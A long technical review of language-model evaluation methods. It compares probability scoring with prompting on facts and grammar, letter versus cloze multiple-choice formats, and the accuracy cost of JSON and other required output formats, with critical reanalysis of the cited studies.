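The model assigns "Hanoi" about 18 times the probability of "Ho Chi Minh City", yet the false statement has the lower perplexity because "Chi Minh City" is easy to predict after "Ho". Bondielli and colleagues checked that their statements were about as long as the questions and answers they came from, and that the statements for a question usually followed the same template. Neither check ensures that competing answers have the same length. Statement accuracy may therefore level off partly because of the scoring rule, even if larger models have learned more facts.

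Bondielli and colleagues also found that, for most models, the perplexities of the first and second choices were almost the same on average. The exceptions were mainly models of 4 to 10 billion parameters. They conclude that a model's preferences among the statements are often diffuse, and that larger size and instruction tuning help it turn those preferences into a definite answer.

But averaging over tokens would shrink the margin even if the preference were clear. Suppose two 30-token statements differ only in their last token, and the model assigns the right word three times the probability of the wrong one. Their perplexities then differ by less than 4%. The small margins cannot be pure noise, since statement ranking did far better than chance on SciQ, but a slight change of wording could reverse many of the choices. Scoring only the answer, given the start of the statement, would help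 to show whether the preference is weak or only looks weak because of averaging.

*Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (Kauf, Lenci and colleagues, 2024) found that results depend on whether one scores a single word or the whole sentence. The study used sentences such as "The girl had a little beak and a bright yellow tail", which makes sense if the girl has dressed up as a canary. Six models with 7 billion parameters gave "beak" a higher probability after a sentence about the costume than after an unhelpful sentence in 90% to 99% of cases. Scoring the whole sentence lowered the rate to between 76% and 84%. The model adjusts after the surprising word, so the words that follow can be easy to predict even in the version that makes no sense.

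### Where probability scoring works well

Kauf and colleagues' main experiment is also the best reply to the objections about wording. They compared plausible sentences with implausible ones, and made many of the pairs by swapping two nouns, as in "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". Both sentences contain the same words, so a difference in their probability scores can't be due to length or word frequency.

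The six models were the base and tuned versions of Mistral, Falcon and MPT. Probability scoring chose the plausible sentence 93% to 97% of the time when the swapped version described something impossible, such as a laptop buying a teacher. When the swapped version was only unlikely, as with the nanny, the figure was 71% to 82%, compared with 95% for people. Prompting was much less dependable. Both the base and tuned versions of Falcon and MPT stayed at chance with all four main prompts.

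Mistral was an exception. On the harder pairs, its tuned version scored 84% when the prompt presented both sentences and asked which was more plausible, compared with 73% with probability scoring. With a longer prompt that defined plausibility and presented one sentence at a time, it scored 50%, which is chance. A well-chosen prompt can therefore beat probability scoring even at 7 billion parameters, but an evaluator can't assume that the same prompt will work on another model or that a similar prompt will work on Mistral.

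Language models can learn something close to plausibility from next-word prediction, since people write about nannies tutoring boys more often than boys tutoring nannies. A fact about nerve cells in a medical exam, however, may appear rarely in any wording. Even for everyday events, how often people write about something is an imperfect guide to how plausible it is. Kauf and colleagues note that people tend to report what is new or unusual and leave out what everyone knows.

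### The dispute over grammar

The sharpest disagreement about the two methods concerns grammar, and it began with a study of large OpenAI models. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) tested two GPT-3 models, davinci2 and davinci3, and ChatGPT on 80 sentences, half of them ungrammatical. They asked each model "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" ten times for every sentence.

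The models were right 57% of the time and answered yes 75% of the time. None did better than chance on the ungrammatical sentences, and all of them sometimes changed their answers when the question was repeated. Taking each model's most frequent answer to a sentence didn't help, since it raised the share of yes answers to 85%. The 80 people who judged the same sentences were more accurate on the ungrammatical ones and more consistent.

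Researchers had treated fluent writing as a sign that models know grammar in a human way. Dentella and colleagues' best argument is that a failure to recognise bad grammar should then count against that claim. If defenders of the claim can dismiss any failed test as unsuitable for models, no result could prove it wrong.

In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (2024), Hu, Mahowald and colleagues replied that people can speak a language without being able to explain its rules, and that asking a model whether a sentence is "grammatically correct" also tests whether it knows what that phrase means. They paired each sentence with a partner to make a minimal pair, and compared the probabilities the models gave the two sentences. By this measure, the two GPT-3 models were right nearly every time, except on sentences with several clauses nested inside one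 another, where people too had scored only 47%. The differences in probability also predicted which sentences people would accept.

They then repeated the prompted test with the exact instructions given to the human participants, which were to answer C for correct or N for not correct. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than the people, and the bias towards yes disappeared in every model except davinci2. Both GPT-3 models still performed near chance, so they passed the probability test but failed the prompted one on closely related material, even with improved instructions.

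Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, objected that the probability test was different from the task people had done, and easier, because people had judged one sentence at a time while the models got a comparison. They argued that if probability reveals grammaticality, some probability cut-off should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The best cut-off they could find classified only 58% to 60% of the sentences correctly, about the same as the original prompted results. They also questioned the scoring of the new prompted answers, where "I will be meeting with John and Karen C" had counted as correct.

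The objection about single sentences is a serious one, and Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, answered it with a simple model of where sentences come from. A speaker has a message m, and usually expresses it correctly but occasionally makes an error. Let ε be the small probability of an error and K the number of different errors the speaker could make. Then, approximately,

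P(grammatical sentence) ≈ P(m) × (1 − ε)

P(same sentence with one error) ≈ P(m) × (1 − ε) × ε / K

Dividing the first by the second gives K/ε. The message has cancelled out, so the comparison reflects only the grammar. If the sentences express different messages, the ratio becomes

(K / ε) × P(message of the grammatical sentence) / P(message of the ungrammatical one)

Suppose the error rate is 1% and there are ten possible errors. An ungrammatical sentence will then be more probable than a grammatical one whenever its message is more than 1,000 times as common as the other's. For instance, GPT-2 gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people usually write about one moon.

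On this account, a single cut-off should work badly even for a model that knows the grammar perfectly. Hu and colleagues confirmed that a single cut-off works badly for GPT-2 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. They mixed grammatical and ungrammatical sentences from several collections and scored them in five ways, some of which correct for length or word frequency. A randomly chosen grammatical sentence outscored a randomly chosen ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time. On matched pairs, the models were right about 80% of the time.

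This is a good defence of comparing matched sentences, but not of comparing answers to factual questions. Two answers to an exam question express different messages, so the message no longer cancels out of the comparison, and the result depends on how often people write each answer. That may be why probability scoring does so well on minimal pairs and so poorly on HEAD-QA v2.

Models may also represent grammaticality separately from probability. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, examined the internal activity of 25 pretrained models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. Each sentence produces a list of numbers, x, in the model's final layer. They averaged these lists separately for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, then subtracted the ungrammatical average from the grammatical one to get θ. After centring the numbers on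 their mean, they classified a new sentence as grammatical if θ · x was above zero. This method classifies one sentence at a time, as Leivada and colleagues had demanded.

Li and Kim fitted the classifier to examples from linguistics papers and a textbook, then tested it on 67 sets of sentences. It succeeded on 13% of the sets for the smallest model and 94% for the largest. To see if it was just detecting improbable sentences, they refitted it on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. Accuracy fell by at most 3.2 percentage points for any model, so probability can't explain most of the result.

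For small models, however, probability scoring still worked better. When Li and Kim used the classifier to compare the two sentences in each pair, it did up to 13 points worse than probability scoring in small models and up to 7 points better in large ones. Replacing probability scoring with this method would therefore underestimate small models the most.

### Can a model report its own probabilities?

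Song and colleagues tested whether prompting and probability scores draw on the same knowledge of grammar, in the study that found prompting better only for models of 70 billion parameters or more. Most models were accurate under both methods, but the methods often disagreed about particular sentences. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was about 0.25. High accuracy under both methods is poor evidence that they draw on the same knowledge, because two unrelated methods that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of two-way choices.

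Song and colleagues then looked for introspection, meaning that a model's answers reflect its own internal state. If a model can report its own probabilities, its prompted answers should match those probabilities better than they match the probabilities of a very similar model. The models they tested included very similar ones, such as versions of OLMo 2 that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. For the grammar test, they used 294 sentence pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed, because easy pairs would make every model look alike.

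The models' answers predicted their own probabilities no better than the similarity between models would suggest, and even within a single model the correlations were small, at most 0.25. The result was the same when the models chose between two possible next words, in ordinary text and in nonsense, and when only the largest models were analysed. Other researchers have found signs of introspection after training models to predict their own behaviour, and Song and colleagues accept that a different set-up might find it.

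They conclude that prompted answers reflect real knowledge of language, but that it differs from the knowledge the model uses to assign probabilities. A small model may therefore answer "Is this sentence grammatical?" correctly and still give the ungrammatical version a higher probability.

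## Why do small models lose marks on multiple-choice letters?

To answer "B", a model must choose an answer and then find its letter. Evaluators can remove the second step by scoring the text of each answer instead of its letter. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a standard for testing language models, shows both formats with the school science question "Earth's core is primarily composed of which of the following materials?" and the options basalt, iron, magma and quartz.

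In the letter format, the prompt contains the question, the options labelled A to D, and the word "Answer:". The evaluator compares the probabilities of the four letters as the next token. In the cloze format, named after fill-in-the-gap exercises, the prompt has the question and "Answer:" but no options. The evaluator adds each option in turn and compares their probabilities, usually after correcting for length or for how common the words are. Suppose a model gives these (invented) probabilities:

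| Format | Basalt | Iron | Magma | Quartz | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloze | 1% | 12% | 6% | 0.5% | Iron |
| Letters, in the order above | A: 40% | B: 30% | C: 18% | D: 12% | Basalt |
| Letters, with basalt and iron swapped | B: 22% | A: 48% | C: 18% | D: 12% | Iron |

The model leans towards iron throughout, but it leans more strongly towards the letter A, so it gets the question wrong when iron is B.

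The cloze format has its own weaknesses. The question says "which of the following" but the prompt doesn't list the options. An option such as "none of the above" makes no sense without the others, and the model splits probability among different wordings of the same answer. The format also takes four runs of the model instead of one.

### Symbol binding

Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, gave the second step its name, symbol binding. In their example, GPT-3 answered "A" when A was pizza, and still answered "A" when they reordered the options and A became French beans. To measure binding, they put a question's n options in every possible order and found the answer that the model chose most often:

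consistency = (orders in which the model chooses its most frequent answer) / n!

Four options can appear in 24 orders. A model that always says "A" chooses each answer in six of them and scores 25%. A model that chooses the same answer in every order scores 100%, even if that answer is wrong, so the score measures binding separately from knowledge.

On 100 science questions, the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 scored close to 25%. GPT-3 did better, but was only about half as consistent as Codex and the largest InstructGPT. OpenAI had made both by training GPT-3 further, on code for Codex and on following instructions for InstructGPT. Jurassic-1, with 178 billion parameters, did worse than GPT-3. Size alone therefore didn't produce binding, and further training of the same model could improve it greatly.

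Accuracy followed the same pattern. On OpenBookQA, GPT-3 scored 41.4% with letters and 57.4% with the best version of cloze scoring, while Codex scored 83.0% with letters and 65.6% with cloze. When Robinson and colleagues randomly changed the capitalisation of the answers, Codex lost an average of 12.4 points under cloze scoring but only 1.3 with letters, because letter scoring doesn't require the model to assign a high probability to text with unusual capitalisation.

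### From the answer to the letter

A model may still choose the wrong letter because it doesn't know the answer, so *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test that needs almost no knowledge. The prompt states the answer ("Corn is yellow. What color is corn?") and lists four lettered colours. When shown three examples and allowed to answer in words, every model tested, down to 0.5 billion parameters, wrote the right colour every time. If a model then gives the wrong letter, the cause is the letter format, not a lack of knowledge.

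They tested versions of Olmo 7B saved during training. Accuracy on the colour test rose from near chance to nearly 100% between training steps 80,000 and 100,000, even though some of those versions still did badly on harder benchmarks. Gu and colleagues saw a similar change in an earlier version of the model on MMLU, a collection of questions from 57 academic subjects. For about the first 400 billion tokens of training, the model's letter score stayed at chance while its cloze score was already well above chance, so a letter test would have missed knowledge the model had. The letter score then rose and overtook the cloze score.

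Wiegreffe and colleagues also looked for where in the network the letter appears. A model processes text in a series of layers. They ran Olmo 7B Instruct on two versions of a question, with the correct answer under a different letter in each. They then copied the activity at the last token from one run into the other, one layer at a time. Copying layer 24 of 32 switched the model's answer to the letter from the other version. Most of this effect came from a single attention head, a component that brings in information from earlier in the text.

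When the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X, Olmo and the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 first favoured A, B, C or D, which weren't in the prompt. They switched to Q, Z, R or X only in late layers. This late switch may be why some models do badly with unfamiliar symbols.

Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, looked earlier in the prompt and found evidence for two separate stages. They studied Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Qwen3 8B on science questions and a version of the colour test. They mainly used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict one piece of information from a model's internal activity.

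At the line break after each option, a probe could predict whether that option was correct, and after the last option, another probe could predict which one the model would choose. To test whether this second probe was detecting the answer or its letter, Wong and colleagues shuffled the letters but left the answers in place, so that the list might run C, A, D, B. At the end of the list, the probe could identify the position of the chosen answer but not its letter. By the last few tokens of the prompt, it could identify the letter but no longer the position. The models seem to choose an answer as soon as they have read the options and attach the letter just before replying.

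A probe can find information that the model never uses, so they also changed the activity directly. They took a normal prompt and an altered one in which the right answer had a different letter, and copied part of the activity from the first run into the second. They measured the effect by the score (the logit) that the model gave to the original letter:

effect = (score after copying − score in the altered run) / (score in the normal run − score in the altered run)

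An effect of 0 means the copying did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the original answer. They first copied only the part of the activity that marks an option as right or wrong. When they had swapped the letters, placing the "right" mark on the option that now had the original letter gave an effect of 0.87 in Llama and 0.45 in Qwen. When they had swapped the answers, the effects were 0.75 and 0.38. Placing the mark on the option with the original text did almost nothing or slightly lowered the score.

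Wong and colleagues infer that the mark is tied to the letter. A simpler explanation is that the option with the original text was already correct, so marking it as right changed little, while marking a wrong option as right made the model choose it. Under both explanations, the mark influences the answer.

They then copied the information about which option had won, which had a negligible effect at the end of the list but a large one at the opening bracket just before the letter. So the winner can be read from the model's activity before that information controls the reply. However, the study covers only two models and one prompt layout, and it examines how models answer rather than why weaker models fail. It shows a step at which binding could go wrong, but the colour test is better evidence that it sometimes does.

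### Letters help on some questions and hurt on others

Small models don't always do better with cloze, so binding can't be the only difference between the formats. *Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared the formats on 22 base and instruction-tuned models with 0.6 to 24 billion parameters. Without examples in the prompt, the models scored an average of 24 to 36 points higher with letters on five benchmarks of science, academic and everyday knowledge. They scored higher with cloze by 36 points on HellaSwag, which tests how a passage should end, by 18 on PIQA, which covers practical tasks, and by 8 on WinoGrande, which tests whom or what a sentence refers to.

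Small models followed the same pattern. On ARC-Challenge, the harder part of ARC, the base version of Qwen3 0.6B scored 63% with letters and 34% with cloze. Part of this gap may come from the cloze prompt, which placed each answer straight after the question without the word "Answer:". But when given five worked examples, the model still scored 66% with letters and 41% with cloze.

HellaSwag gives a clearer view of model size, because its cloze version is ordinary text continuation. Both formats offer four options, so guessing scores 25% in each. These are the results for the Qwen3 base models:

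| Parameters | Letters, no examples | Cloze, no examples | Letters, five examples | Cloze, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 29.7% | 50.7% | 44.1% | 51.3% |
| 1.7 billion | 29.0% | 63.2% | 60.6% | 63.8% |
| 4 billion | 57.1% | 70.8% | 81.7% | 72.5% |
| 8 billion | 29.2% | 75.8% | 85.2% | 76.5% |
| 14 billion | 36.1% | 78.9% | 88.9% | 80.0% |

Without examples, the two largest models lose the most marks when they answer by letter. With five examples, the demand gap falls from 7 points at 0.6 billion parameters to 3 at 1.7 billion, and from 4 billion up, models score about 9 points higher with letters than with cloze. Here, the larger models stand out by picking up the format faster. Letters also let a model compare the endings, which probably helps explain why letter scores overtake cloze scores, so the change doesn't measure binding alone.

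Some small models don't learn the format from examples. With ten examples, the base version of Llama 3.2 1B still scored only 26% on HellaSwag when answering with letters, compared with 63% with cloze. On the easier part of ARC, its letter score fell from 67% with no examples to 38% with ten, while its cloze score rose from 55% to 70%. The number of examples therefore changes which format appears to suit the model better on these questions.

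### Choosing a format for each question

Lee and colleagues chose a format for each question. They first tried rules based on grammar, such as using cloze when an option completes the question as a sentence. These rules lowered scores on most tasks compared with using the better format for the whole benchmark. On OpenBookQA, scores fell by an average of 17 points.

Lee and colleagues then ran each model on training questions in both formats and labelled every question with the format that worked better. If only one format gave the right answer, they generally chose that one. If both did, they chose the one in which the model was clearly more confident. They trained a small classifier to predict these labels. When the classifier chose the format, average scores rose by about 6 points on HellaSwag and 7 each on PIQA and WinoGrande, and changed little on most other benchmarks. They conclude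 that using one format for every question can underestimate what models can do.

There is a serious problem with this conclusion, because the classifier's input includes the position of the correct answer. Suppose a model always answers "A". Its letter score is at chance, but a classifier that knows where the answer is can choose letters whenever the answer is A, and cloze otherwise. On PIQA, which has two options, Llama 3.2 1B scored 49.1% with letters and 76.7% with cloze. If half the correct answers are A, the combined score would be

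0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 76.7% = 88.4%

Lee and colleagues report 88.4%. The same calculation for HellaSwag, with a quarter of the answers under each letter, gives 72.0%, and they report 71.8%. The letter scores also suggest that models were repeating one letter. When given no examples, seven Llama and Mistral models with 1 to 24 billion parameters all scored between 25.1% and 25.3% on HellaSwag. The gains may therefore come from knowing the answer's position. Testing this would require retraining the classifier without that information.

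### Reporting the better of two scores

Gu and colleagues propose a simpler rule, running each benchmark in both formats with five fixed examples and reporting the better score. They developed it on 15 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. On ARC-Challenge, nine did better with cloze, including six with about 7 billion parameters, while StableLM 2, with only 1.6 billion, did better with letters. Cloze underestimated the strongest models. Llama 3 70B, for example, scored 93.7% with letters and 69.0% with cloze.

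Taking the better of a model's cloze and letter scores protects weak models from a format they can't use, but it can exaggerate differences between models. On ARC-Challenge, Llama 2 7B got 54.2% with cloze and Llama 2 13B got 67.3% with letters, a difference of 13 points. On an older public leaderboard that used cloze for both, they were 6 points apart. Some of the larger model's lead under this rule therefore comes from its ability to use the letter format. The rule also raises scores slightly by chance. On a test of this length, a model that guessed independently in both formats would gain about 0.7 points on average.

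*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the open OLMo 2 models, follows the rule for ten multiple-choice benchmarks. Using only letters is risky with models of about 1 billion parameters. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) drops the letter version of MMLU from its main comparison of 1-billion-parameter models because all of them scored at chance, and uses cloze accuracy instead. It also reports how well each model predicts the text of the correct answer, which can reveal progress before accuracy improves. Yet Llama 3.2 1B scored 42% on MMLU with letters in Lee and colleagues' test, so an evaluator has to check whether the particular model can use the format.

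### What training a tiny model reveals

Another way to avoid letters is to change the model. Sood and Savelka (2026), in *Punching Above Their Weight*, replaced the part of Qwen3 that predicts the next token with a classification head, which gives each possible answer a single score. The model reads the question with one answer at a time and produces a list of numbers, h, at the last token. The head multiplies these by learned weights, w, and adds up the results:

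score = w · h

The model chooses the answer with the highest score. Training raises the correct answer's score relative to the others. The head adds only 1,024 parameters to the 0.6-billion-parameter model, but Sood and Savelka also trained small add-on components throughout the network. For comparison, they trained the same models to produce the correct letter.

At 0.6 billion parameters, the head beat letter training by 2 to 3 points on four of five benchmarks and made no significant difference on ARC-Challenge. At 4 and 8 billion, none of the differences was significant. This suggests that answering with letters still lowers the smallest model's scores a little, even after thousands of training examples. But the gains over the untrained model were far larger, and either method produced most of them.

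To judge whether training revealed knowledge or added it, one can compare the trained model with what prompting alone achieves. Lee and colleagues tested the same Qwen3 0.6B with a different prompt:

| Benchmark | Letters, no examples (Sood and Savelka) | Letters, no examples (Lee and colleagues) | Letters, five examples (Lee and colleagues) | After letter training | After head training | Training questions |
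|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 27.6% | 52.1% | 59.5% | 64.0% | 63.6% | 1,119 |
| HellaSwag | 25.6% | 25.8% | 40.7% | 78.5% | 81.0% | 39,905 |
| PIQA | 51.5% | 50.8% | 60.8% | 74.7% | 77.8% | 16,113 |

On ARC-Challenge, letter training raised the score by 36 points, but a different prompt with five examples had already recovered 32 of them. The model therefore already had most of this ability, but Sood and Savelka's first prompt didn't show it. Training on about 1,100 questions is also unlikely to have taught the model the science needed for a different set of questions.

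The gain on HellaSwag looks more like new learning. The best score without training was 45%, from cloze, 33 points below the score after letter training. Sood and Savelka also trained a model on the correct endings alone, and its score rose only from 36% to 41% when they ranked endings by total probability. The large gains came from training on right and wrong endings together, which could teach a model how this benchmark's wrong endings tend to read. Holtzman and colleagues found that GPT-3 could beat chance on HellaSwag from the endings alone, so the endings do contain clues. The model may still have had some ability that no prompt brought out. Because Sood and Savelka trained and tested on the same benchmark, their results can't show how much of the improvement would carry over to other passages.

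Letter training raised the 0.6-billion-parameter model's letter score on HellaSwag by 53 points. But when Sood and Savelka ranked the endings by the total probability the model gave them, it scored 36.5%, almost the same as the 36.3% it scored before training.

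## Does obeying an output format cost small models reasoning accuracy?

Answering with a letter is a light requirement compared with what software often demands. A program that books meetings may need the reply in JSON and will usually have a schema, which lists the fields the reply must contain and the type of value in each. Format cost measures how such a requirement affects accuracy:

format cost = accuracy when the model answers freely − accuracy when it must use the required format

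A model that solves 80% of a set of problems in its own words and 72% in JSON has a format cost of 8 points. A negative cost means the format helped.

An evaluator can simply ask for the format in the prompt, or can also enforce it through constrained decoding. Before the model picks each token, a program works out which tokens would keep the text valid, sets the probability of all the others to zero, and rescales the rest:

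P_constrained(allowed token) = P(token) / total probability of all allowed tokens

This keeps the text valid, but the program checks only the next token, which can distort the answer. In a made-up example, the format allows only "yes" and "not sure". Without the constraint, the model writes "yes" 40% of the time and starts with "not" 60% of the time, nearly always continuing with "really". It writes "not sure" only 0.6% of the time, so "yes" is by far the more likely of the two valid answers. Under constrained decoding, the model still starts with "not" 60% of the time but then has to continue with "sure", so the share of "not sure" answers rises from 0.6% to 60%.

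### Asking for a format and enforcing it

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that language models reason significantly worse when they have to answer in formats such as JSON and XML. Their schemas had only two fields, one for the reasoning and one for the answer, so a complicated layout can't explain the drop. Much of the research that followed tried to improve constrained decoding, on the assumption that it caused the drop.

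Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested that assumption in *The Format Tax*. (This is a different Lee from the one whose team compared letters with cloze.) They tested ten instruction-tuned models, six of them open-weight (anyone can download their parameters), on competition mathematics from MATH-500, graduate-level science questions from GPQA, logic puzzles from ZebraLogic, and writing tasks. Each model answered freely and in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. The structured answers again had one field for reasoning and one for the answer.

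On the three reasoning tests, the open-weight models averaged 61.5% when they answered freely, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format, and 55.7% when constrained decoding also enforced it. The request alone accounts for about 4 of the 6 points lost. Enforcement raised the share of valid replies from 56% to 92% but did not improve accuracy.

In these figures, a correct answer counts even if it breaks the required format. Lee and colleagues also had a language model judge the math answers, because their automatic scorer kept missing correct answers inside formatted replies. The average drop in accuracy from requiring a format on MATH-500 was 10.1 points with the automatic scorer and 6.6 with the judge, so about a third of the apparent drop was a scoring error.

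Accuracy may drop partly because models show less of their working when a prompt asks for a format. Formatted replies were shorter than free-form ones 71% of the time, and answers were most likely to change from right to wrong when the two replies differed greatly in length.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about where the loss comes from, using 200 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. Asking for JSON lowered accuracy only slightly or even raised it, while enforcing JSON lowered it by 1.2 points for Qwen3 8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B are almost the same size, so parameter count can't explain why Llama lost about twenty times as much. The split Lee and colleagues found is an average over their models and tasks, and an evaluator can't assume it holds for another model.

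### Large and small models from the same family

Two of the model families in *The Format Tax* include both a small and a larger model. The table gives the drop in accuracy from obeying an output format, in percentage points, averaged over the four formats. The "all three" columns cover the three reasoning tests.

| Model | Free accuracy, all three | Asking, all three | Asking and enforcing, all three | Asking, MATH-500 | Asking and enforcing, MATH-500 |
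|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | 6.6 | 8.7 | 5.7 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 67.1% | 5.8 | 8.0 | 5.4 | 9.1 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7% | 3.5 | 6.7 | 4.5 | 8.6 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | 0.9 | 2.3 | 4.3 | 6.7 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 42.9% | 3.4 | 4.8 | 6.5 | 12.8 |

The smaller model loses slightly more accuracy in both families, and a few odd results account for a good part of the difference. One LaTeX prompt lowered Qwen3 8B's accuracy on ZebraLogic by 31 points, far more than any other prompt did. Excluding the LaTeX results on ZebraLogic for both Qwen models, asking for a format lowers accuracy by 5.7 points at 8 billion parameters and 5.9 at 32 billion.

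The larger OLMo had a different problem on ZebraLogic. When it could answer freely, 16% of its replies were guesses with no reasoning. A format with a reasoning field prevented this, so the format appeared to help. Excluding ZebraLogic, asking for a format lowers accuracy by 4.4 points for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo and 3.3 points for the 32-billion-parameter one. The larger model is also a newer version, so size isn't the only difference between them.

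SmolLM3 3B's average misleadingly suggests that it copes with formats better than Qwen3 8B does. It scored 22.9% on GPQA when answering freely, and guessing among four options scores 25%. A model at chance has no accuracy to lose, and a format can even raise its score by making it name one of the options. MATH-500 is a fairer test because SmolLM3 solved 67% of those problems when answering freely, and there it lost the most accuracy of the five models. JSON alone lowered its score by 12 points when the prompt asked for it and by 23 when constrained decoding enforced it. This fits the idea that formats hurt small models more, but SmolLM3 is only one model, and it comes from another family.

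Asking for LaTeX also lowered scores on writing tasks. A language model acting as judge rated Qwen3 8B's writing 13.7 points lower and Qwen3 32B's 6.8 points lower. When Lee and colleagues removed the LaTeX commands and had only the prose judged, the losses were 10.1 and 7.8 points.

Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, tested models small enough to run on people's own devices. The problems were simple puzzles, such as working out how many balls are left in a box or who holds a key after two swaps. Ray compared JSON requested in the prompt with JSON enforced by constrained decoding, so these figures leave out any cost of the request itself:

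| Model | JSON requested | JSON enforced | Loss in points | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 14.6% | 2.7% | 11.9 | 82% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 31.7% | 11.7% | 20.0 | 63% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 39.0% | 23.7% | 15.3 | 39% |

As models get larger, the loss in percentage points rises and then falls, partly because the smallest model had only 14.6 points to lose. As a share of each model's starting accuracy, the loss shrinks steadily with size. But the pattern doesn't hold across families, since SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters, did better when the schema was enforced. Part of the loss may come from the enforced schema having room only for the answer, while a model that was merely asked for JSON could still write out its working.

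Ray had Qwen2.5 1.5B fill in the details of a meeting by copying them from a request. Accuracy was 91.5% when the prompt asked for JSON and 48.0% when constrained decoding enforced it, although every reply was valid both times. Nearly all the extra errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting. A lack of written reasoning can't explain the drop, since the model only had to copy the details.

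This is odd, because removing invalid tokens shouldn't change a reply that is already valid if the model always picks its most probable token. The program may have enforced extra rules, such as a fixed order of fields or particular spacing, or it may have had a bug. Ray found that SmolLM2's accuracy on the puzzles changed when a different program enforced the format. A poor score under constrained decoding may therefore reflect the software as well as the model.

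### Answering first and formatting afterwards

If a model can reason but has trouble doing so inside a format, letting it answer before formatting should restore its accuracy. Lee and colleagues tested this by asking the model the question without mentioning a format, then, in a second call, giving it the question and its own answer and asking for the required format. Compared with a single formatted reply, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format and lowered it in two. The average gain was 6.8 points.

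Qwen3 8B scored 8 points lower on MATH-500 and 11 points lower on ZebraLogic when it gave a single formatted reply than when it answered freely. With two calls, it scored 1 point lower than the free answer on MATH-500 and 1 point higher on ZebraLogic. The parameters were the same throughout, so the format had masked an ability the model still had.

On GPQA, though, Qwen3 8B scored 7 points above its free score when it used two calls. Reformatting alone shouldn't improve an answer. The second call included the question, so the model may have finished or corrected its first attempt, and some of the recovery elsewhere could have the same cause. A comparison with two calls in plain text would show how much of the improvement comes from a second try.

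Letting a model reason in a hidden scratchpad before it replies also helped in 43 of the 72 combinations but made 11 worse. In a small test of four models, with 20 examples of each type of puzzle, Ray found that models scored 40.7% when they solved the puzzle first and formatted the answer afterwards. They scored 36.5% when they replied in JSON with a field for a short explanation, and 26.8% when the JSON had room only for the answer.

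### Long schemas, hard problems and short replies

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, argues that requiring a format lowers accuracy when the task already leaves the model little spare capacity. The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The developers haven't disclosed these models' parameter counts, so the results are evidence about spare capacity and only indirectly about size.

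Fan's JSON schema was much longer than the one in *The Format Tax*. It had 25 fields, which required the model to restate the problem, estimate its difficulty, list possible mistakes and check every step. Such a long prompt might do harm by itself, so Fan wrote a control that asked for the same content in ordinary prose. The match was approximate, at 1,280 characters for the prose prompt and 1,774 for the JSON one. The basic prompt, which asked the model to think step by step, had 82. These are the results on 100 problems from the hardest level of the MATH collection:

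| Model | Basic prompt | Detailed prose | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

The detailed instructions lowered Haiku's score by 8 points, and putting the same content into JSON lowered it by another 28. On the easier GSM8K problems, no model lost more than 4 points with JSON.

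Most of Haiku's loss came from the 2,048-token limit Fan had set on replies. Of Haiku's 100 JSON replies, 49 hit the limit, and 45 of those had a wrong answer. When Fan raised the limit to 8,192 tokens, Haiku's JSON score rose to 84.0%, less than 5 points below its score with the basic prompt and higher than its score with detailed prose. So little of the 28-point difference seems to reflect trouble with JSON itself.

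GPT-4o-mini never hit the limit, and raising the limit improved its JSON score only from 34% to 36%. It scored 19 points lower with JSON than with detailed prose, which is better evidence that filling in a format can interfere with reasoning.

Even GPT-4o-mini lost little accuracy from JSON alone. It scored 58.3% with a two-field schema, for reasoning and an answer, compared with 59.0% for the basic prompt in the same set of runs. Haiku scored higher with the schema, at 90.3% compared with 86.0%. GPT-4o-mini's loss appeared as the schema grew, although Fan notes that prompt length, number of fields and nesting all increased together. Removing the reasoning field also hurt accuracy. GPT-4o fell from 56.3% to 17.0% when the schema had room only for the answer.

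Fan also had the models solve each problem in plain language and then put the solution into JSON, all in a single reply. Haiku scored 82.0% this way, compared with 54.3% when it reasoned inside the long schema, and GPT-4o-mini scored 56.7%, compared with 37.4%. Fan takes this as evidence that reasoning and formatting compete.

But the schema in this test was also far shorter. That alone could explain Haiku's whole recovery, because Haiku scored 86.0% with a schema of about the same size and no plain-language stage. GPT-4o-mini scored only 47.1% with that schema, so answering in plain language first probably did help it.

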